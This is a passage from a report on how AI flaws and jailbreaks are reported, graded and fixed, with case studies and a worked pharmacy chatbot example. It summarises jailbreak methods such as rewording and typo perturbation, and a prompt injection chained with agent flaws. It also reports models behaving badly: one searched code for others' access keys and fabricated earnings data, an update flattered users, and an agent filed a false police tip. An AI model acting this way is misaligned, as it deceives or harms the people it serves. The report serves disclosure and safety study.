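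Another five vendors excluded failures that they couldn't reproduce reliably. This rule suits conventional software much better than generative models, which may fail on only a few tries in a hundred. A finder can partly address this problem by reporting a failure rate, such as 6 failures in 150 tries, and including the conversations. But a vendor that requires a failure to occur on every try will reject most of the failures that matter to ordinary customers.

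Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database depends heavily on news coverage, and these problems are more likely to make the news than security holes that a company quietly fixes, so the real gap may be smaller.

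A vendor's policy also does not always reflect what the vendor does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. Eight vendors directed reports about AI to a separate form or address and offered no reward for them. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so some have probably changed since.

The study left out companies that only add a chatbot to their website, so it would not have covered the pharmacy. A preliminary look suggested that smaller firms using off-the-shelf AI had not yet adopted policies for AI flaws. These firms also depend on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that they either forward relevant reports to the supplier or tell finders which AI services they use. The nurse cannot tell whose model the pharmacy uses, so forwarding is the better option for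 her.

### Secrecy agreements and self-graded severity

When researchers find a jailbreak in a leading model, the company may welcome their report only if they agree never to talk about it.

In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, criticised these arrangements in AI Frontiers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but people must apply to take part. Successful applicants sign a secrecy agreement, and the company grades their findings against a rubric they can't see.

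Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the secrecy is too broad. Anthropic's terms cover "even resolved" jailbreaks, so the secrecy continues after the company fixes the problem. A universal jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and it is unclear from the agreements whether the finder may warn them. Conventional security researchers usually agreed to stay silent for a few months, and could still tell other affected companies privately during that time.

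People who refuse to sign, or whose applications fail, have nowhere safe to take a dangerous finding. Some publish on social media. Barton-Cooper sent one report to an address at xAI and received only an automated response.

Their second objection is that a company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. It may even prefer not to acknowledge the report, because a written record that it knew of a danger could help someone who later sues. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and in its experience they listen but dispute how severe the findings are.

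This establishes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that companies grade unfairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no count of findings that a developer rated too low, and outsiders would struggle to compile one because the agreements cover the findings they would need to compare.

There is a good argument for some secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to every attacker who reads about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this is unsafe. The danger may continue after the fix, because altered versions of an attack sometimes get past a retrained filter, and models that people have already downloaded may never be fixed. So it could be sensible to keep the exact wording of a serious jailbreak secret for years.

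But the agreements restrict more than that argument justifies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They want people who find failures to be free to describe their work in general terms once the failure is fixed or a set period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers. They also want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

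Anthropic already runs something close to this for cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in that field without signing a secrecy agreement, warn other companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. The company does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these looser rules to outside pressure, because the US government had cut off access to the model over an alleged jailbreak of this type. It is hard to see why a finder should be free to warn other companies about a jailbreak for cyberattacks but not about one for biological weapons.

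Google rejects the idea of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button, which produced no acknowledgement, and a form for illegal content, which carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a method that works across many requests.

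Google is right that a report rarely leads to a fix for the underlying weakness in a model. It could also point to the number of reports a reward might attract. Reading the successful attacks from Gray Swan's November contest would take more than 2,600 hours at one minute each. But a developer can still add a reported attack to its regression tests and retrain a filter on it, often from a handful of examples, while it works on the underlying weakness. The volume is a reason to sort reports by severity, which requires a scale.

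### Shared severity scales

Software security has had a common scale for nearly two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of something similar for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after working on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores four things:

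- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Other considerations, such as the developer having no quick way to block the technique, can raise that level, but nothing can lower it.

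One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell in old code. The grader first scores capability gain. Every security scanner already detects this flaw, so the attacker has gained nothing and the score is 0. A 0 on capability gain ends the grading, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy or widely known the technique is. The same jailbreak would have been rated higher in December 2021, when no other tool could find Log4Shell.

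This makes sense as a measure of added danger. But according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the tools used for comparison include other AI models. A jailbreak is therefore rated less severe when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Each company could then point to the others as a reason not to hurry.

A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its grade. The higher grade accurately reflects the danger, but it also gives impatient finders a reason to publish if they want the company to take their report more seriously.

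Resilient Cyber worries more about who controls the scale. The companies whose models are being evaluated would own and maintain it, as if software vendors graded their own flaws. The newsletter would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to run it. The dispute that led to the draft illustrates the problem. Amazon researchers had allegedly got Claude Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Anthropic's own tests then showed that several less capable models could do the same, so such a jailbreak would presumably score low for capability gain on Anthropic's scale. That score may well be right, but it would be more convincing from an assessor other than Anthropic, which had just lost access to its customers.

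US agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, but the government has since switched to an approach that also considers the circumstances of each flaw. A score for a flaw in isolation doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it or what an attacker could reach through it. Scores for jailbreaks have the same limits, since a jailbreak matters much more once the pharmacy's chatbot can cancel orders.

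In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria roughly match the first three parts of Anthropic's draft. More companies would back a scale from the Forum, but they would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

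Neither proposal would help with the nurse's report. She did not jailbreak anything, and bad dosing advice gives an attacker no new capability, so a scale based on what attackers gain would rate it harmless. The pharmacist's own four-level policy works better because it grades the possible injury to the customer.

### Proposals for a common clearing house

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a dozen organisations may need a day or more just to fill in their reporting forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Many will report the flaw to only one company, which has little incentive to tell its competitors.

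At a workshop in 2024, researchers asked for standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share what people who find flaws learn. In 2025, Longpre and more than 30 others turned these ideas into a proposal that AI companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. On 1 July 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released a demo of FLARE-AI, which puts part of the proposal into practice.

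A finder using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise the finder fills in between six and 30 fields and receives a report in a standard format that software can read. The finder then chooses recipients from a list of developers, security bodies and incident databases.

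People who find a flaw can report it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw an official identification number and publish a notice. A report about one product could therefore reach the developers of other products with the same weakness, which an individual finder would have little chance of identifying.

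At its launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes by having security researchers report real flaws they had found, but left it to later work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster handling. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports. As a result, nobody can use it to count reported flaws or see how long they have gone without a fix.

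The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would grade every jailbreak on one scale, warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics for each model. Its grading would replace self-grading, which FLARE-AI leaves in place because recipients still decide how serious a report is. But the clearing house would need the cooperation of the companies whose discretion it removes, and attackers would want to steal its collection of jailbreaks.

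The US government has also ordered a clearing house, but for software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" among the tasks in Executive Order 14409, with a deadline of 2 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the Treasury is to lead the clearinghouse, which is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. That remit might cover a prompt injection that lets an attacker run code, but probably not a jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons advice or a dangerous dose.

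### Deadlines for disclosure

Few companies have committed to publishing what they learn within a set time. OpenAI made this commitment on 16 September 2026 for cases in which its own models act against their instructions or its intentions. Under the process that Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other companies, take longer. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

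OpenAI published six incidents at the same time, including one in which a model searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened the previous October, about 11 months before publication. A deadline that starts when somebody flags a case does not limit how long the case can go unnoticed before then.

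The commitment is voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details. It sets a deadline for telling the public but not for fixing the failure. Only employees can start the process, so it does little directly for outsiders who find failures. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, researchers and regulators, and similar deadlines for outside reports would be a natural extension.

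The pharmacy could act before there is an industry standard by putting a link under every chat for reporting a dangerous answer and promising a reply from a person within one working day. The pharmacist would grade the nurse's report the same morning, and the team could stop the chatbot from answering questions about opened packs until a fix passed the tests. The team should then tell the nurse what it changed and ask her to try again.

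## How quickly known failures are fixed after release

The pharmacy can start on a fix once the nurse's report reaches someone who can act on it. How long the fix seems to take depends partly on which start and end dates are used, and a company that reports its own speed can choose dates that make it look faster.

### Choosing a clock

Suppose the chatbot first gives a dangerous answer about an opened pack on 3 June. Nobody notices until the nurse gets such an answer on 11 June. She writes to the help desk, which passes her message to the team on 15 June. That afternoon the team stops the chatbot from answering questions about opened packs. On 26 June a permanent fix passes its tests.

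| Clock starts | Days to first mitigation | Days to checked fix |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence, 3 June | 12 | 23 |
| Detection, 11 June | 4 | 15 |
| Report reaches the team, 15 June | 0 | 11 |

A mitigation is anything that reduces the harm while engineers work on the cause. The pharmacy could truthfully say that it acted on the day it heard of the problem, even though its customers had been at risk for 12 days.

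Counting time from the first occurrence is best for estimating harm. If 50 customers a day ask about opened packs and 4% of them get dangerous advice, two people a day are at risk, or 24 in the 12 days before the mitigation. A faster help desk would have spared eight of them. A faster permanent fix would have restored a useful service sooner, but it wouldn't have reduced the number at risk because the chatbot had already stopped answering.

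Measuring the time to a fix from when the failure was reported is fairer for judging how a company responds, since a company can't fix a failure it doesn't know about. But a company judged only this way has little reason to look for failures itself.

People also disagree about when a failure counts as fixed. Companies usually announce a fix when they deploy it. Checking the fix takes longer, because someone has to try new wordings of the prompts that caused the failure and confirm that legitimate requests still work.

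### Counting the failures that remain open

Suppose a team has known about ten failures for 90 days. It fixed six of them, on days 1, 4, 9, 20, 35 and 60, and four are still open. The six fixes took 21.5 days on average, and the team could publish that figure as its time to fix. But it took until day 35 to fix half of the ten, and the average for all ten will be at least 48.9 days because the last four have already been open for 90.

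An average that counts only fixed failures can also look better when a team leaves a failure unfixed. If the team had never fixed the failure it fixed on day 60, its average would have been 13.8 days.

The half-life, the time by which a team has fixed half of its failures, avoids this problem because it also counts open failures. It is still imprecise when there are few failures. If these ten were a random sample of the team's failures, an interval with at least 95% confidence for the true half-life would run from 4 days to more than 90.

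Real records are untidier, because some failures are new when somebody counts them. Suppose two of the four open failures had been known for only 15 days. It would be misleading to leave them out, or to treat them as if they had gone 90 days without a fix. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each failure only for as long as people have known about it. At each fix, it multiplies the share still open by

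1 − (failures fixed that day / failures open and under observation just before).

The fixes on days 1, 4 and 9 bring the share of failures still open down to 70%. The two recent failures then drop out of the count, which leaves five. The fix on day 20 multiplies the share by 4/5, the one on day 35 by 3/4 and the one on day 60 by 2/3. This gives an estimate of 28% still open after 60 days, compared with 40% if we ignored the difference in age. The half-life is still 35 days. This assumes that recent failures are about as hard to fix as older ones.

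### Jailbreaks that circulated in 2023

The best early evidence on how long public jailbreaks keep working comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped similar ones into families. They then combined five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and tried each combination five times.

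The researchers repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched with. They also tried 129 jailbreaks from smaller families. The table shows how often the model answered the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 main jailbreaks | Best of the 55 | Average of the 129 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
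| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The first jailbreak in the oldest family appeared on 8 January. The June version, released five months later, barely reduced the success rate, but by November most of the jailbreaks had stopped working. If the oldest family followed the average, OpenAI took between five and ten months to block it. The range can't be narrowed because the study tested only three versions. Some of the other jailbreaks appeared later in the year, so OpenAI had less time to respond to them.

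In November, adding a jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer it. With some jailbreaks, it refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

That safeguard worked poorly against new wordings. When the researchers added typos to 10% of the words, the success rate of the best jailbreak rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. For a typical jailbreak, fewer than ten altered versions were enough to beat the success rate of the original. Three of the less common jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without changes. OpenAI had blocked many known texts but had not fixed the failure mode by the standard the pharmacy uses for its own repairs.

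The success rates overstate the danger because the restricted subjects included political campaigning and legal advice, which the model often discussed without a jailbreak. For illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to four model developers, including OpenAI. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, a research group that had released an open model, had acknowledged the report. OpenAI's model had improved anyway, so a developer that doesn't acknowledge a report may still be fixing the failures.

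Developers now rely more on separate filters, so five to ten months is probably too long an estimate for fixing a well-known jailbreak of a leading model today. Weakness to rewording is still common, though.

### Security flaws in companies' AI products

Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a customer's software, and it records which flaws the customer later fixes. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) covers tests of products built on language models from 2022 to 2025. Customers had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws, the lowest share for any type of test. But the fixes they did make took 19 days on average, the shortest time for any type.

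SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* reports that fixes for AI flaws usually took between a week and a month, compared with a median of 67 days for flaws of all kinds. From the same data, AI flaws could be described as either the fastest to be fixed or the least likely to be fixed. Cobalt calls the speed "perhaps misleading" because it thinks customers chose the simpler repairs and could not fix flaws that depended on another company's model. The pharmacy would also be unable to fix a flaw itself if its supplier had to change the model.

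The next edition, the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), suggests some progress. It analysed more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations. The share of serious AI flaws that customers had fixed rose from 21% to 38%, though it was still the lowest for any type of test.

The average time to fix a serious flaw also rose, from 19 to 36 days. In *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, Cobalt attributes this to customers finally tackling harder flaws, which may require them to redesign a product, retrain a model or work with a supplier. Customers used to fix 21 of every 100 serious flaws and now fix 38. If the 21 easier ones still take 19 days on average, the other 17 must take an average of about 57 days.

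The explanation is plausible, but the figures would also fit a general slowdown in which customers fixed more flaws of every kind and took longer to fix each one. The calculation is rough because Cobalt described the 19-day figure as a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026.

Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* recommends measuring half-life, the time taken to fix half of the flaws found, because it reflects both speed and completeness. Across all types of software, the half-life of serious flaws was 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. Only 38% of serious AI flaws have been fixed, so AI products as a group may not have reached a half-life at all, unless many of the open flaws are very recent.

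The organisations that fix flaws fastest and those that fix them slowest start with about the same share of serious flaws, according to the Cyentia Institute, so the difference in speed seems to come from what they do after the test. Organisations that test continuously are 4.5 times as likely to fix critical flaws within three days as those that test occasionally or only to satisfy a rule, but the continuous testers may also have better engineers or more money. Managers are a poor source on repair speed, since 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines but only 15% of security practitioners agreed.

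Cobalt has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more testing. Its customers have also chosen to pay for a test, so they may fix more flaws than the average company. Companies leave some flaws open deliberately, accepting the risk to get a product out sooner.

The data are also little help in estimating how long a company would take to fix a harmful answer, such as dangerous advice about an opened pack of tablets. The most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI products, at 19.4%, was SQL injection, an old attack on databases that has nothing to do with language models. By 2026 the most common finding was prompt injection, for which Cobalt says there is no complete patch.

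### Dated cases

For other kinds of failure, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The table lists six, with the clock that the published dates allow.

| Failure | Kind | First mitigation | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent hijacking, July 2025 | Security flaw combined with prompt injection | Within one business day of the report | Fixed, according to OpenAI |
| Flattery by GPT-4o, April 2025 | Side effect of an update | 3 days after release began | Earlier version back after about 5 days |
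| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Help with cyberattacks | Same day as a government order | Model back with a new filter after 19 days |
| Sexualised images from Grok, from December 2025 | Weak safeguards on a new feature | 11 days after the feature appeared | Testers still got such images after about 30 days |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI, October 2025 | Help with weapons | Unknown | Only an automated reply at least nine months later |
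| False police tip from Claude, July 2026 | Unintended action by an agent | About two months before detection and reporting | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

#### Fixed within days

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fastest fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and act for a user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website the user had logged in to.

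CAISI's team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The attack had several steps that depended on each other, so OpenAI may have needed to block only one of them. The agent may still have been vulnerable to other prompt injections after the fix.

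The same account describes more than a dozen reports from the UK AI Security Institute about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others to further training of its filters. The two sides met about once a week from May to August 2025, and the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI gives no fix times for any of these changes and provides a date only for the fastest repair, but retraining a filter probably took longer than a day.

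Patch announcements often omit the date on which a flaw was reported, which we need to calculate the time to fix. For example, CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) describes two more flaws that OpenAI fixed. One could have let an attacker steal access keys through the coding tool Codex, and the other could have leaked ChatGPT users' data through a hidden channel.

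OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually complete timeline of a failure in behaviour. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

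This was quick, but the response time could reasonably be measured from before release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had an older version that it preferred. The rollback removed the flattery that the update had introduced, but not any that the older version already had. OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Working out how to use those ratings safely would take longer than five days. In the meantime, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

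#### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The Amazon report that led to the US export controls of 12 June 2026 included one case in which Claude Fable 5 supplied code to exploit a software flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The suspension stopped the jailbreak completely, but it also stopped all legitimate use of the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

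*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. The 19 days between the order and the model's return are a poor measure of how long the engineering took, because Anthropic could have finished its new filter well before officials agreed to lift the controls. To measure the time from report to mitigation, we would also need to know when Amazon first reported the jailbreak.

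Anthropic disputed that the failure justified a shutdown. In its statement at the time, it called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If the company was right about the severity, a suspension was a much larger response than the jailbreak needed. A short time to mitigation doesn't show that the response was a good one, since shutting down a system after every minor failure would also produce a short time.

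The Decoder reports that the permanent fix, a new filter, blocks the kind of request in Amazon's report but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic would need to do more work to reduce those refusals, as it did with its biology filter, so the date of the model's return marks only when the original problem was fixed.

#### Grok's images after the announced fix

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X offered a feature that let users alter photos of real people, including to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. According to The Independent, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexualised images in 11 days, including almost 25,000 that contained children.

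The estimate has weaknesses. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok made from written descriptions. Even if the true number of altered photos was a tenth of the estimate, each day of delay would have added more than 25,000.

On 9 January xAI limited photo editing to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but did not change what it could do. On 14 January xAI announced a block on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). If the announcement counts as the fix, the time to fix was 16 days.

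The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok by submitting clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the images to degrade the person.

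The reporters tried another 43 requests on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 (67%), down from 82% in the first test. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the tests, and the company did not answer its questions. The reporters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing large numbers of such images, so the January changes had worked there.

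Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. This suggests that the technology of early 2026 could have prevented Grok's failure. The failure was also predictable, since people had used AI to undress women in photos for years before Grok offered photo editing.

Complaints continued after the tests. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a June investigation by WIRED found explicit images of well-known women still available on Grok's platform. This does not prove that Grok was still making new ones. The company removed the links that WIRED had found, but like blocking the name of one painkiller, this fixes only the reported examples and may leave the underlying failure in place.

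In July a British MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The regulator Ofcom had also opened an inquiry into X over the images. By October Ofcom was warning X about illegal hate and terrorist content as well, although it acknowledged some improvement there (The News International, 2026, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*).

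#### No reply, or nobody looking

Some reported failures have no known fix date. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI. He included screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts blacked out. When he and Adam Gleave published their criticism in AI Frontiers on 3 August 2026, he had still received only an automated reply.

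The company may have blocked the jailbreak without telling him. But in tests in July 2026, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for the newer Grok 4.5 more easily than for any of the three other models it tested, so xAI probably had not fixed the general weakness.

FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers, but even so it finds that the developers decide when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any given finding.

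The false police tip shows how much time can pass before the period for reporting a failure begins. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

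Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations, a strong mitigation that was easy to apply once the company understood the problem. Nearly all of the delay occurred because the company had not noticed the problem. For agents that can act on other people's websites, a developer could probably shorten the delay more by checking logs every day than by making repairs faster.

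### Do publicised errors become rarer?

Factual errors rarely have a fix date, because there is no single moment when a chatbot stops making things up. Organisations that repeat the same kind of test can at least show whether the errors become less common.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating online. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later.

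The comparison overstates how much the chatbots worsened, because they declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from about 26% to 35%. The rest of the original rise came from developers making their chatbots less reluctant to discuss the news.

NewsGuard also changes the false claims between audits to keep up with the news. Its results therefore measure how chatbots handle new falsehoods, so a developer could correct every error from one audit and still do no better on the next.

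The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. In its own test earlier that year, the BBC had found such problems in 51% of answers. The later test included many more countries and languages, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement.

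Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, including about a quarter of those from Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Repeating the original questions would show whether Microsoft had fixed those errors, and asking about different states and deadlines would show whether the improvement extended to other questions.

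None of these tests shows a clear decline in factual errors after publicity. The particular errors that journalists exposed may have become less common, but to detect that, an auditor would have to keep a fixed set of old questions alongside the new ones. The pharmacy's regression set and hidden questions serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

### How typical the published cases are

The fastest repairs were possible because the company could change something it fully controlled. OpenAI could bring back an earlier model or close a hole in its software, and Anthropic could switch off internet access. Neither had to teach a model better judgement. Companies can at least mitigate failures of this kind within days of detecting them.

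Factual errors and jailbreaks that people can reword last longer, because a developer can correct every known example without removing the underlying tendency. But technical difficulty does not explain every slow response. Three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted, and a developer needs no research to answer an email about a chemical weapon.

The published cases probably include too many very fast and very slow fixes. Companies have good reason to publicise a one-day repair, as OpenAI did, and journalists and frustrated researchers write about failures that last for months. A moderately serious flaw fixed in seven weeks would interest neither group. Secrecy agreements hide other cases, and nobody can date an unnoticed failure. An average of the six cases in the table would therefore be meaningless, although they do show how quickly a company can fix a failure.

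Cobalt's data come closer to showing how quickly failures are typically fixed, but they mainly cover security flaws in products that companies have paid to have tested. For harmful advice, Shen and colleagues' tests of three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 are still more systematic than most later evidence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to publish how long each model's failures take to fix. This would help a great deal if the clearing house included unfixed failures in the figures and stated when it starts timing. If it left out unfixed failures, a developer could improve its average by fixing the easy failures and leaving the hard ones open.

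The pharmacy could keep a record in a spreadsheet, with columns for the first occurrence, detection, report, first mitigation and tested fix. The last column should stay empty until someone other than the engineer who made the fix has tested it.

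## Whether fixes last in later versions

Suppose the pharmacy's spreadsheet shows a tested fix for every serious failure. Three months later, the company that supplies its model releases a more capable one, and the pharmacy switches. Within a week the chatbot is again giving dosing advice in reply to questions about orders. The fix, an instruction to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist, is still in place. The old model followed it even when the question was mainly about an order, but the new model follows it only when a customer asks about a dose directly.

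### How a fixed failure returns

A fix can stop working when anything it relies on changes. A developer that trains a new base model has to repeat the safety training, and a failure can return if the examples that fixed it are missing from that training or work less well on the new model.

Changing the safety examples can also change which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models' weaknesses prompt by prompt. When two models shared a training recipe and differed only in the training run, their weaknesses to 2,000 prompts from one jailbreak collection correlated at 0.85. When the researchers kept the run and changed the safety examples, the correlation fell to 0.39. The same change left a correlation of 0.82 on 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of attack.

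Further training for an unrelated purpose is another risk. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on entirely harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A model with extra medical training would not necessarily be safer for the pharmacy. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Only seven violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts, which is no better than chance.

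Failures can also return while the model stays the same. Someone might shorten the system instructions and delete the line about dosing, or loosen a filter to reduce over-refusal. A new tool can bypass an old fix. If the pharmacy lets the chatbot email order summaries, a privacy check that covers only the chat window won't stop it from sending a wife's prescription to her husband. A fix tied to particular words, like the pharmacy's list of 60, may seem to work until customers phrase their questions differently.

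### Testing successive versions

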